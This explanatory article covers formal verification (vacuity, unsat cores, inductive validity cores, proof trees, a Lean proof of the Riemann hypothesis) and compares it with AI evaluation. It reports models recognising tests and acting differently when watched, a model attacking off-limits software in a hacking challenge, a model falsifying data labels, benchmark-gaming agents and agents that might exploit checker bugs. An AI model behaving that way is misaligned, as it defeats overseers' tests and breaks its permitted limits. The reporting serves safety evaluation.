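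### Recognising a test

Researchers measure whether a model recognises a test by reading its reasoning, asking it, or examining its internal state.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read Astra's reasoning in its own safety tests. OpenAI reports that the model mentioned it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Given how often this happened and that testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

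OpenAI also looks for what it calls oversight gaming. A second model reads the reasoning in runs that passed and flags those where the good behaviour seems to follow from thoughts about grading or monitoring. This flag is close to what a developer needs to know, but OpenAI acknowledges that it is an interpretation of the reasoning and does not establish that these thoughts caused the behaviour.

Reading the reasoning gives only a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by UK AISI of two versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus:

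| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Someone who only read the reasoning would have concluded that recognition was becoming rarer.

Asking has the opposite weakness, since the question itself may suggest to the model that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of logs from tests and from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each log came from. Each log's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The paper reports the probability that a random test log scores higher than a random log from real use, where 0.5 is chance. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The paper treats these results as an upper limit on what a model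 would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly.

Examining a model's internal state avoids both problems in principle, but the methods are not yet reliable. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified the situation as a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading the model's internal state could reliably predict when the sign would appear. However, the model added the sign mainly on exam-style questions. It did so in 99.7% of answers on one general-knowledge test but only 5% on a set of harmful requests, so the finding may not carry over to safety tests.

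### The effect of recognition

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of a test changed its safety-related behaviour, and others in which doing so had little or no effect. The direction of the effect can also vary. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links a model's compliance with a request to whether it thinks the test is about its abilities or its safety.

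Recognizing a test can also make a model's failure look worse than it is. In one of UK AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked outside software projects that were off limits, and its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that everything is simulated, the failures are weaker evidence of danger. But UK AISI points out that other models have called part of an environment simulated when it was real, and then gone beyond what they were allowed to do.

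Readers can't always correct for this using published figures. Anthropic's reviewers used tools that read the model's internal state, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit logs, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe. The criticism is fair, because an audit with a 43% rate can still be valid if the model would have made much the same choices anyway.

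OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and Sol, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. To partly correct for test recognition, OpenAI then excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, and the reduction was about 57%. Recognising tests and saying so therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, but recognising them without saying so still might.

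### How far the comparison with vacuity goes

Running an idle agent through an evaluation is an extreme coverage check in Ball and Kupferman's terms, because it replaces the system and leaves the grader unchanged. A pass by the idle agent resembles a vacuous pass, but looking in the log for the temptation is closer to a vacuity check. It is much like looking for a run of the controller in which a request is pending.

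The evidence is also weaker for an AI evaluation than for a model checker, which can prove that part of a property made no difference in any run of the model. For P2, the checker needs to try only the hardest value for each part. An AI evaluation has no single agent equivalent to that hardest value. An idle agent would have missed the problem with the SWE-Lancer archive, and an agent that overwrites archives would have missed τ-Bench's impossible tasks.

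If an idle agent passes a task in a control run, the task doesn't require ability, and no further statistics are necessary. But a failed control run rules out only the shortcut it tested.

When the agent's behaviour varies between runs, the evidence is statistical and applies only to the situation tested. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate below about 0.015% with 95% confidence. This limit applies only when the prompt includes the explanation, and the rate without it was at least ten times higher.

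Developers can automate the search for shortcuts they haven't thought of. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to attack benchmarks. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and on most of them it reached nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. On four benchmarks, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

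Those repairs cover the attacks that BenchJack found, but a more capable agent may find others. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, the grader or the agent changes. The vacuity check on P2 needs repeating only if the controller, its assumptions or the property changes.

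## Finding which parts of a system a pass depends on

P2 passes if the receiver is never unready for long, but it also passes if somebody leaves the request line switched off. The two proofs use different rules. Vacuity detection distinguishes such passes by changing the property. An engineer can also keep the property unchanged and find out which parts of the system the proof needed.

### Contradictions and unsat cores

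A solver proves P1 by showing that its negation, with a on while p is off, contradicts C3 (a is "p and ready").

That argument does not use C1 or C2. The unsat core, the set of constraints that already contradict one another, is C3 and the negation of P1. The negation is part of the check, so it is simpler to leave it out and say that P1 depends only on C3.

To get a core from the solver, the tool gives each rule a switch, an extra true-or-false variable. The solver receives "if switch 3 is on, then C3" instead of C3. It then checks whether all the constraints can hold with every switch on. If they can't, the solver reports a set of switches enough to produce the contradiction. This set may contain switches the contradiction doesn't need, so the tool can turn them off one at a time and rerun the solver.

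C2, the rule that stores requests, is missing from the core, so P1's pass says nothing about how the controller stores them.

Slicing would not have revealed this, because it keeps every rule that can influence the variables in the property. P1 mentions both a and p, so a slice would contain C1, C2 and C3. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016) give a similar example in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*. A program combines each input with a running total using some function f, takes the absolute value of the result, and adds that to the total. The property is that the total never goes below zero. Slicing keeps f because its output feeds into the total, but the core leaves f out because an absolute value can't be negative, whatever f returns.

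### Proof by induction

P1 needs only one step at a time. To prove P2 with C4 ("req is always false"), the tool has to rule out a bad run of any length, and it can't write out infinitely many steps. Induction replaces them with two checks, one for the start and one for every later step:

I(s) ⇒ P(s)

P(s) and T(s, s′) ⇒ P(s′)

Here s is a state of the system, s′ is the next state, I is the starting condition, T is the set of rules that link one state to the next, and ⇒ means "implies".

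A true property can fail the second check because of an unreachable state. The tool can then strengthen the proof by assuming that the property held for the last k steps instead of one, which is called k-induction, or by proving a lemma, an extra fact that rules out unreachable states.

For P2 with C4, a convenient lemma is "p is off":

- At the start, C1 turns p off.
- If p is off at one step, it is off at the next. C2 turns p on only if a request arrives or one is already waiting, and C4 rules out new requests.
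- P2 demands an acknowledgement only when p is on, so it follows from the lemma.

This proof uses C1, C2 and C4. Together they form an inductive validity core, a set of parts of the model that is enough to prove the property. Ghassabani and colleagues define it as a subset S of the rules in T such that P still holds when S replaces T.

The definition always keeps the starting condition I, so strictly speaking C1 could not be a part. JKind, the model checker in which the researchers built their method, avoids this by adding a blank state before the first step, so that starting values become rules for leaving that state. JKind reads models in Lustre, a language that describes a system as a list of equations, and treats each equation as one part. C1 and C2 would normally share an equation, but an engineer can write them as two equations so that each can appear in the core on its own.

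### Computing a core

The fast method of Ghassabani and colleagues works from a finished proof:

1. Give every part of the model a switch.
2. Prove the property, and keep the lemmas and the value of k that the proof used.
3. Find the smallest k for which the proof still works, since the later steps are cheaper when k is small.
4. Discard unnecessary lemmas. Find the lemmas the property needs, then the lemmas those need, and so on.
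5. Run both induction checks again with all the switches on, and take a minimal unsat core.

Discarding lemmas matters because each one the tool keeps can add rules to the core. Suppose the tool had also proved "a is never on", which is true with C4 but depends on C3. If it kept that lemma, C3 would appear in the core, and P2's pass would look less suspicious than it should.

Even so, the result may be larger than necessary, mainly because the method only considers lemmas the tool has already found. If the tool's only lemma were "p and a are both off", it could not prove that lemma without C3. A different proof of P2 does not need C3, but the tool would have to search for it. An optional last step therefore removes one part at a time and reruns the whole model checker, leaving the part out if the property still passes.

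| Part removed | Does P2 still pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | No | A request can be pending at the start, with a receiver that is never ready |
| C2 | No | p can come on without a request |
| C3 | Yes | p never comes on, so a doesn't matter |
| C4 | No | The original counterexample returns |

That leaves {C1, C2, C4}. The tool needs to try removing each part only once. Rules can only exclude runs, so adding rules to a core never stops it from being a core. A part that was necessary early in the process therefore stays necessary after the tool removes others.

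Ghassabani and colleagues prove that deciding whether a core is minimal is as hard as model checking. The problem is therefore undecidable for many kinds of system, so the last step, checking that the core is minimal, may never finish.

### Reading the cores of P2

P2 is a property about acknowledgements, and C3 is the only rule that produces them. A proof of P2 that doesn't use C3 should make an engineer suspicious. This proof uses C4, a test setting, which explains why it doesn't need C3.

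Let C5 be the assumption that the receiver is never unready for more than two steps in a row. With C5 in place of C4, the healthy version of P2 has the minimal core {C2, C3, C5}. C2 keeps a request pending, C5 guarantees a ready signal within three steps, and C3 then produces an acknowledgement. C1 is not needed because the argument also works for a request that was pending from the start.

A core can be empty. For example, if a language model tries to repair P2 by changing it to "whenever p, then a or not a", the proof needs no rules because the new property is always true.

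These cores don't flag suspect assumptions. C4 and C5 are both assumptions, and only someone who knows the product can tell that one belongs there and the other doesn't. But comparing a few rules with what the proof should need is much easier than reviewing every assumption in a large model.

### The JKind experiments

Ghassabani and colleagues tested their methods on 476 models whose properties JKind could prove. Most were small, with 6 to 40 equations, but 81 models came from recent projects, including avionics and medical devices, and these typically had over 300. The results depend on the solver, and the table gives those for Z3 and Yices, the two fastest:

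| Method | Average time for the core | Average addition to proof time | Guaranteed minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method, Z3 | 0.2 seconds | 17% | No |
| Fast method, Yices | 0.6 seconds | 52% | No |
| Fast method, then removal, Z3 | 93 seconds | 3,190% | If it finishes |
| Fast method, then removal, Yices | 92 seconds | 3,196% | If it finishes |

A few difficult models probably account for most of the time in the last two rows. Nine reached the one-hour limit, and if each counts as 3,600 seconds, the rest took about 25 seconds on average. Removing parts from the full model without running the fast method first timed out on 19 models.

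The fast method's cores were on average 21% larger than the minimal ones, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for an answer in under a second. The worst was 725% larger, though, so an engineer who finds an unexpected part in a fast core should run the removal step before drawing conclusions from it. Slices averaged about five times the size of the fast cores.

To measure how much cores differ, the researchers computed 13 for each model, 12 with different combinations of solver and proof method and one by removal alone. They compared each pair of cores A and B using the Jaccard distance:

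d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance between two cores is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no parts in common. P2's two cores, {C1, C2, C4} and {C2, C3, C5}, share one part out of five, so their distance is 0.8. In the experiment, the average distance was 0.026, but the highest was 0.878.

The low average suggests that the choice of solver has little effect on the core. It is weaker evidence that most properties have only one minimal core, because none of the 13 runs was designed to look for a different one. Some of the differences may also come from unnecessary parts in the fast cores.

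### When one core misleads

Suppose the engineer adds C5 to the controller and forgets that C4 is still there. P2's pass is still vacuous, because no request ever arrives in this model. But P2 now has two minimal cores, {C1, C2, C4} and {C2, C3, C5}, and a tool that stops after one may report the second. The engineer would then see the storage rule, the acknowledgement rule and a sensible assumption about the receiver, and would conclude that the pass is meaningful.

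The core is correct, since those three rules do prove P2. It just doesn't show that another set of rules proves it as well. An engineer therefore needs to know which of these a tool has returned:

- Some core: enough to prove the property, perhaps with parts to spare.
- A minimal core: enough to prove it, but not if any one part is missing.
- All minimal cores: every such set.
- The MUST set: the parts that occur in every minimal core. Without any one of them the property fails, whatever else the model contains.

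Parts that occur in some minimal cores but not all are called MAY parts, and parts that occur in none are irrelevant to the property. With C4 and C5 both present, C2 is P2's only MUST part. C3 is necessary within its own core, but P2 would still pass without C3 in the full model because of C4.

With five rules there are 32 subsets to consider, and the number doubles with every extra rule. Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek, in *Efficient Generation of All Minimal Inductive Validity Cores*, avoid checking most of them. If a subset proves the property, so does any larger set that contains it, and if a subset fails, so does any smaller set within it. Their algorithm repeatedly takes one of the largest subsets it hasn't ruled out:

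- If the property passes, the algorithm shrinks the subset to a minimal core, records it, and rules out everything that contains it.
- If the property fails, the algorithm rules out everything inside the subset.

For P2 this takes seven checks, plus the work of shrinking. Two checks produce the two cores. One shows that P2 cannot pass without C2. The other four show that C2 is not enough for P2 to pass if each core is missing a rule. On average, finding all minimal cores took about 1.6 times as long as finding one. If a check runs out of time, the algorithm treats it as a fail and warns that the results may be approximate.

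That seems well worth it for an important property. The researchers believed that several commercial tools compute something similar, called "proof cores", but knew of none that had an option to find them all.

### Redundancy that doesn't work

Kind 2, another model checker for Lustre, can return a small core, a minimal core, all minimal cores or the MUST set. It can also compute minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of parts whose removal makes the property fail, and it is minimal if removing any smaller group within it would not. When P2 has both cores, {C2} is a minimal cut set, and so is {C3, C4}, because removing those two parts breaks both proofs.

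Larraz, Laurent and Tinelli, in *Merit and Blame Assignment with Kind 2*, show why it is useful to know which parts of a system a pass depends on, using the example of an aircraft that must stay below a certain altitude. The aircraft has three altimeters, each accurate to within a fixed error, and a voting component that averages the two readings closest to each other. The controller points the nose down when this average comes too near the limit. The designers want the aircraft to stay below the limit even if one altimeter fails.

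Kind 2 proves the altitude property and returns a core with nine of the model's 14 parts, including the accuracy assumptions for all three altimeters. This core is minimal, and the MUST set, which contains the parts found in every minimal core, has the same nine. The property therefore depends on every altimeter being accurate, and the redundancy doesn't protect it if one is not.

One faulty altimeter can push the voter's error past the 10 metres that the controller allows for. Suppose the aircraft is at 1,000 metres and each good altimeter is accurate to within 10 metres. The two good altimeters may read 990 and 1,010 while the faulty one reads 971. The voter averages the closest pair, 971 and 990, and reports 980.5, which is 19.5 metres too low.

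Larraz and colleagues doubled the allowance. Kind 2 then found three minimal cores of eight parts each, and each core included a different pair of altimeters. The minimal cut sets were the three pairs of altimeters and six single parts that were not altimeters. The aircraft can now tolerate one failed altimeter but not two. The property passed both before and after the repair, so the verdict alone would not have revealed the flaw.

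### Traceability, coverage and changes

Certification standards for safety-critical systems usually require a traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to the parts of the design that implement it. Engineers often fill it in by hand, and some tools guess the links from the wording of the documents. Ghassabani and colleagues consider both approaches inaccurate and propose reading the links from cores instead. For the controller with C5, the table would be:

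| Part | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| C1, p starts off | | needed? No |
| C2, how requests are stored | | Yes |
| C3, when to acknowledge | Yes | Yes |
| C5, the receiver assumption | | Yes |

A blank or a "No" means that the property doesn't depend on the part.

The C1 row shows that neither property needs C1. Without C1, p could be on at the start, and the controller would acknowledge a request that nobody sent. P1 was meant to rule this out, but it only compares a with p and doesn't check p against the requests. The engineer should add a property such as "no acknowledgement comes before the first request", whose core is {C1, C2, C3}.

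One way to measure coverage is to look for parts of the system that no property depends on. The older way is mutation, which makes small changes to the system and rechecks the properties. Ghassabani and colleagues expect cores to take considerably less computation than mutation, since one proof can provide information about every part, but they did not measure how much mutation takes.

Cores and mutation can also disagree. If a part is outside a core, no change to it can make the property fail, so a core rules out at once all the changes that mutation would have to test one by one. But a part inside a core may be only partly covered. Suppose a mutation shortens C2 to "the next p is p and not a", so that the controller ignores every request. P1 and P2 both pass, and so does the new property about the first request. P2 needs C2 only to keep a waiting request waiting, but the core doesn't show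 this because it includes C2 as a single part. Splitting C2 into smaller rules would reveal the gap, and adding the property "whenever req, then p at the next step" would close it.

Coverage scores also depend on which core the tool happens to find. In a second aircraft example, from Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek, a switch turns on a device if either of two altimeters reads below a threshold. The property is that the device is on if both do. There are two minimal cores, one for each altimeter. The model has seven equations besides the property, and the score could be any of these:

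| Equations counted as covered | Number | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Those in one minimal core | 3 | 43% |
| Those in any minimal core | 4 | 57% |
| Those in every minimal core | 2 | 29% |

All three are legitimate, so a coverage figure means little unless the engineer says which one it is. Similarly, a traceability matrix built from one core would link the requirement to one altimeter and leave out the other.

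Cores can also save work after a change. P1 depends only on C3, so an engineer who edits C2 doesn't have to prove P1 again. An engineer who has all the minimal cores can also skip the recheck after changing any one MAY part, because at least one proof doesn't use it. Changing several MAY parts at once may still require a recheck. For example, changing the equations for both altimeters could break both proofs.

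Deleting a MUST part certainly makes the property fail, but an edit may be harmless. Changing C3 to "a is p", for example, leaves P1 passing, even though Larraz and colleagues say that a change to a MUST part will definitely affect the property. Engineers can use the MUST set to find which properties to check again, but they still have to run the model checker to learn whether those properties pass.

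### A verdict that rests on limited capabilities

Conclusions about the risk from an AI system can also depend on several claims, but there is no proof from which to extract a core. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) into eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Others concern how likely serious misalignment is and whether safeguards would limit the harm.

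METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

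Anthropic and METR thus reached similar verdicts for different reasons. METR's reasoning has the advantage of not requiring much confidence in the alignment training, but it may not hold for long because AI companies are working to remove the capability limits it depends on. Even if a more capable model had the same training and safeguards, METR's main reason for calling the risk low would no longer apply.

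The pace of progress gives a rough idea of how quickly this could happen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A safety margin that would have lasted a year at the old pace would last six months at the new one, or four to nine months across the range.

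No chart shows the size of that margin, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" as one limitation of its argument. On the separate risk of AI automating AI research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

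If C5 stops being true, the engineer can delete it and rerun the model checker to get a counterexample. No such check exists for an AI model that exceeds the limits METR relied on. The training or safeguards might still keep the risk low, but METR did not think the report established that. The verdict would change from pass to unknown, and someone would have to argue again that the risk is low.

Developers can prepare for this by stating in a risk report which models its verdict covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. If a verdict depends on models having limited capabilities, the natural scope is all models up to a given capability level, with a new review due before any model exceeds it.

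## Displaying a proof for people to inspect

An unsat core lists the parts of a system that a proof needed, but an engineer has to look at the proof itself to see how it combined them.

A program can recheck a proof, which guards against bugs in the tool that found it, and a person can read the proof to learn why the verdict holds. Rechecking requires every step, but a reader needs only the few that are central to the argument and usually can't find them among all the others.

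### Certificates from a model checker

A model checker that proves a property can return an invariant as its certificate. An invariant is a statement about the system's state that is true at the start and stays true. If Inv is the invariant, a separate program has to confirm three conditions:

I(s) ⇒ Inv(s)

Inv(s) and T(s, s′) ⇒ Inv(s′)

Inv(s) ⇒ P(s)

The first two conditions are the induction checks again, with Inv in place of the property P. The third is that every state satisfying Inv also satisfies P. Finding Inv is the hard part, and the program doesn't need a record of how the model checker did it.

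Take P2 with C5, the assumption that the receiver is never unready for more than two steps in a row. Both involve counting steps, so the model needs two counters, which start at 0:

- w is the number of steps in a row, up to now, that a request has been pending without an acknowledgement.
- u is the number of steps in a row, up to now, that the receiver has been unready.

P2 then means that w never goes above 2. That statement can't serve as the invariant, because it allows a state in which w is 2 and u is 0, and one more unready step would take w to 3. The system never reaches that state, but the second condition still fails. The invariant "w ≤ u ≤ 2" works:

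- At the start, both counters are 0.
- If the receiver is ready, any pending request gets its acknowledgement and both counters return to 0. If it is unready, u goes up by 1 and w goes up by at most 1, so w is still no larger than u. C5 stops u from passing 2.
- If w ≤ u and u ≤ 2, then w ≤ 2.

This invariant, that a request never waits longer than the receiver has been unready, also explains why the controller passed. The program would also accept a far less helpful invariant that just lists the nine combinations of p, w and u the controller can reach, because that list meets the same three conditions. Invariants that tools find automatically are often more like this list than like a one-sentence explanation.

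Engineers usually check the conditions with a solver, which searches for a state that violates each one and should return "unsatisfiable" all three times. An engineer who doesn't want to take those results on trust can have the solver produce a proof of each. cvc5 can output a proof as a graph for drawing software, which is useful for small examples. But a proof of a hard problem can have millions of steps, so an engineer who wants to understand the result is usually better off with the unsat core.

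### A proof tree in place of true or false

A runtime monitor checks a single run, so its proofs can be much shorter. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Lima, Herasimau and colleagues) describes Explanator2, a monitor for properties with time limits. Explanator2 returns a proof tree, in which each statement follows from the statements below it, whereas most monitors of this type return only true or false for each moment in the log.

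The tool builds the tree from a fixed set of rules, which follow the meaning of the property closely. Here are three of them in words:

- An event occurs at a given time if the log has it at that time, and otherwise it doesn't.
- "If x, then y" fails when x holds and y fails.
- "x at some time in the last n units" fails when x fails at every logged moment in that period.

Suppose a policy says that every payment needs an approval within the preceding 3 time units. The log has an approval at time 1, a login at time 4 and a payment at time 6. The policy fails at time 6, and this is the tree:

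- At 6, "if payment, then approval in the last 3 units" fails.
  - At 6, there is a payment.
  - At 6, "approval in the last 3 units" fails.
    - At 4, there is no approval.
    - At 6, there is no approval.

The period runs from time 3 to time 6, and the only log entries in that period are at times 4 and 6. The approval at time 1 is not in the tree because the proof doesn't need it, but an engineer would probably ask about it first.

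Explanator2 helps here by showing the verdicts next to the log. Each row of its table is a moment in the log, and the columns are the events and the parts of the property. When the engineer clicks on the failed verdict at time 6, the display highlights the period from 3 to 6 and the verdicts that justify the failure. Above the highlighted rows, the engineer can see that the approval came at time 1, two units too early.

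The engineer still has to decide whether the payment system accepted an old approval, the limit is too short, or the log is incomplete. If somebody approved the payment at time 5 but the system didn't record it, every step of the tree is correct about the log, but the conclusion about the payment is wrong.

### Who checks the monitor

Explanator2 can pass each tree to a separate checker. For the payment, the checker confirms that the log has a payment at 6, uses the time limit to find the relevant entries, at 4 and 6, and confirms that neither is an approval. It would reject a tree that left out the entry at 4, even though there was no approval then, because the rule requires a branch for every entry in the period.

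Lima and colleagues used Isabelle, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, to prove that this checker accepts only correct trees. They did not verify the monitor itself, but they wrote a second, verified monitor to test whether Explanator2's trees were as small as possible. In their speed tests, which used logs of 100,000 events, the verified monitor exceeded the 200-second limit even on the smallest properties. A fast monitor with a verified checker is a good compromise, since the checker will reject any incorrect tree that a bug in the monitor produces.

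Producing trees adds little time. Explanator2 was about as fast as most of its competitors on properties about the past, and slightly slower when properties also referred to the future. It used more memory than they did, because a proof may contain the entire log.

### One reason out of several

A failure can have more than one proof. In one of Lima and colleagues' examples, the same failure has a six-step proof and a nine-step proof. Explanator2 returns a proof with the fewest steps because small proofs tend to be easier to understand. This is a sensible default, but a short proof can leave out a second problem.

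*Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, presents WhyMon, a monitor that extends the method to events that carry data, such as names and file numbers. In one example, the policy is that when an author publishes a file, one of the author's managers must have approved it within the previous seven days. Charlie publishes file 152 on day 10. The log has one approval of that file, by Mallory on day 0.

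WhyMon's tree proves the violation by showing that nobody approved file 152 on day 4 or day 10, the only days in the period with log entries. A later approval by Mallory, which an engineer might take to be the fix, would also have broken the policy, because Mallory was Alice's manager and had never been Charlie's. The tree gives a sufficient reason for the failure, but removing that reason doesn't guarantee a pass. Oeritte has the same weakness with an AND block whose inputs are both false.

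A claim about "nobody" is also harder to prove than it looks, because there is no limit to the names a log could contain. Names that don't appear in the log all behave alike, so WhyMon covers them in one branch of the proof and displays them together as "Other".

WhyMon gives trees for passes as well as failures. If an author published nothing, the tree for that author shows only that there was no publication, so the engineer can see without running another check that the pass was vacuous. The tool's "light" mode, described in Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel's *WHYMON*, drops explanations that contain only passes and shortens the passing parts of the rest. This makes violations easier to find, but it isn't the right mode for deciding whether a policy was tested.

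### How much of the proof to show

Designers of these displays can choose between the full proof, a collapsed tree and highlighted source:

- The full proof contains everything, so a program can recheck it. For a person it works only when the proof is about as short as the payment example.
- A collapsed tree starts with the verdict, and the reader opens one branch at a time. Nothing is lost, but the reader has to know which branch is worth opening.
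- Highlighted source marks the relevant places in something the engineer already knows, such as a log, a program or a wiring diagram. IBM's red dots are an example. On the payment log, similar dots would mark the payment at 6 and the missing approvals at 4 and 6, without showing how they combine to break the policy.

Explanator2 and WhyMon combine the last two, which seems the best choice for an engineer investigating a violation.

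Proof assistants, such as Isabelle and Lean, serve a different reader, the person writing or repairing a proof. In Lean's editor, moving the cursor to a line shows the facts available there and the goal that remains. This view is very useful for that work but less useful for following the overall argument, because it shows one step at a time.

There is little evidence that proof trees help the people who use them. Lima and colleagues believe that Explanator2 significantly improves the user's experience, but they measured only running time and memory use, and did not test whether people find faults more easily with a tree than without one.

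### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that no paper accompanied it because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the Lean code at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take more than 16 years.

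Nobody had to read it to know that it was correct. A formal proof, as Hales (2026) defines it in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, is one "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math" and the basic rules of logic, usually by computer. One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified both the statement and the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

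They used four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard:

| Question | Who or what answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted Mathlib's version |
| Does the code compile? | Computers belonging to dozens of people, which all produced the same exported proof |
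| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs that compared the theorem with a separate copy of the statement |
| Is every step valid? | Several proof checkers |

Only the first question required people to read mathematics.

### What people had to read

The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state in Lean. The line means that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. The negative even numbers are known zeros that the hypothesis leaves out. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no finite value there, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

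Reading that line is not enough, because its meaning depends on how Mathlib defines the zeta function. Before the proof existed, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described how the library treats the function and formally states the hypothesis, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

Small mistakes in a statement can matter a great deal. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would notice this mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove than the real theorem is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds, much as P2 passes when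 somebody leaves C4 in place.

The axioms also need a human decision. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and an author who is stuck on a step could declare it as one. A program can list the axioms behind a theorem, but people have to judge whether they are acceptable. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found only Lean's three standard ones:

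- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- If a collection is not empty, one can choose a member of it.
- If a definition treats two things as equivalent, they become equal in the new collection it creates.

The amount of reading varies widely between theorems. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions behind that statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Engineers are usually closer to this situation than to the number theorists' situation. The property, the model and the assumptions may be long, no community of experts has vetted them, and they must also match a real device.

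### What they left to the checkers

The library could in principle contain a proof of a different theorem under the same name. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and ran two independent programs to confirm that the library's theorem matches it exactly.

The kernel, a small program that the rest of Lean depends on, checks the steps of every Lean proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs that year, and that people found a number of them in the kernel and in other Lean checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound.

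Sutherland's export of the Riemann proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. Con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and an independent checker called nanoda took 28 minutes on 80.

The older version of con-leche that came with Lean declined the proof because it did not support one type of definition. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. Sutherland rightly recorded the first result as a refusal to decide and the other five as timeouts. A display with only a tick and a cross could not have shown either outcome.

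Anthropic's AI was also involved in the checking, since Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. This is less of a concern because the checkers are separate programs, and Sutherland published the files so anyone can repeat the runs.

### Maps and shorter versions

The certificate settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians also want to know why, and several people have tried to make the proof easier to follow.

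*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is a map that shows each file as a rectangle, which the reader can click to see the code. It separates the two files that contain the whole claim from the 175,185 that support it, which helps anyone checking the statement. The map also colours files by area of mathematics, but the colours are a rough guide to where to look because they come from an automatic classifier whose labels match a language model's only about half the time.

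A second website, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), works more like a collapsed tree. It reduces the argument to 14 components and links each step to the Lean source. The top level has only three stages. The first bounds certain sums over prime numbers, the second uses that bound to rule out zeros on one side of the line where the real part is ½, and the third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule them out on the other side. The site also marks which implications a checker has confirmed separately, so a reader can accept the bound for now and study how the hypothesis follows from it.

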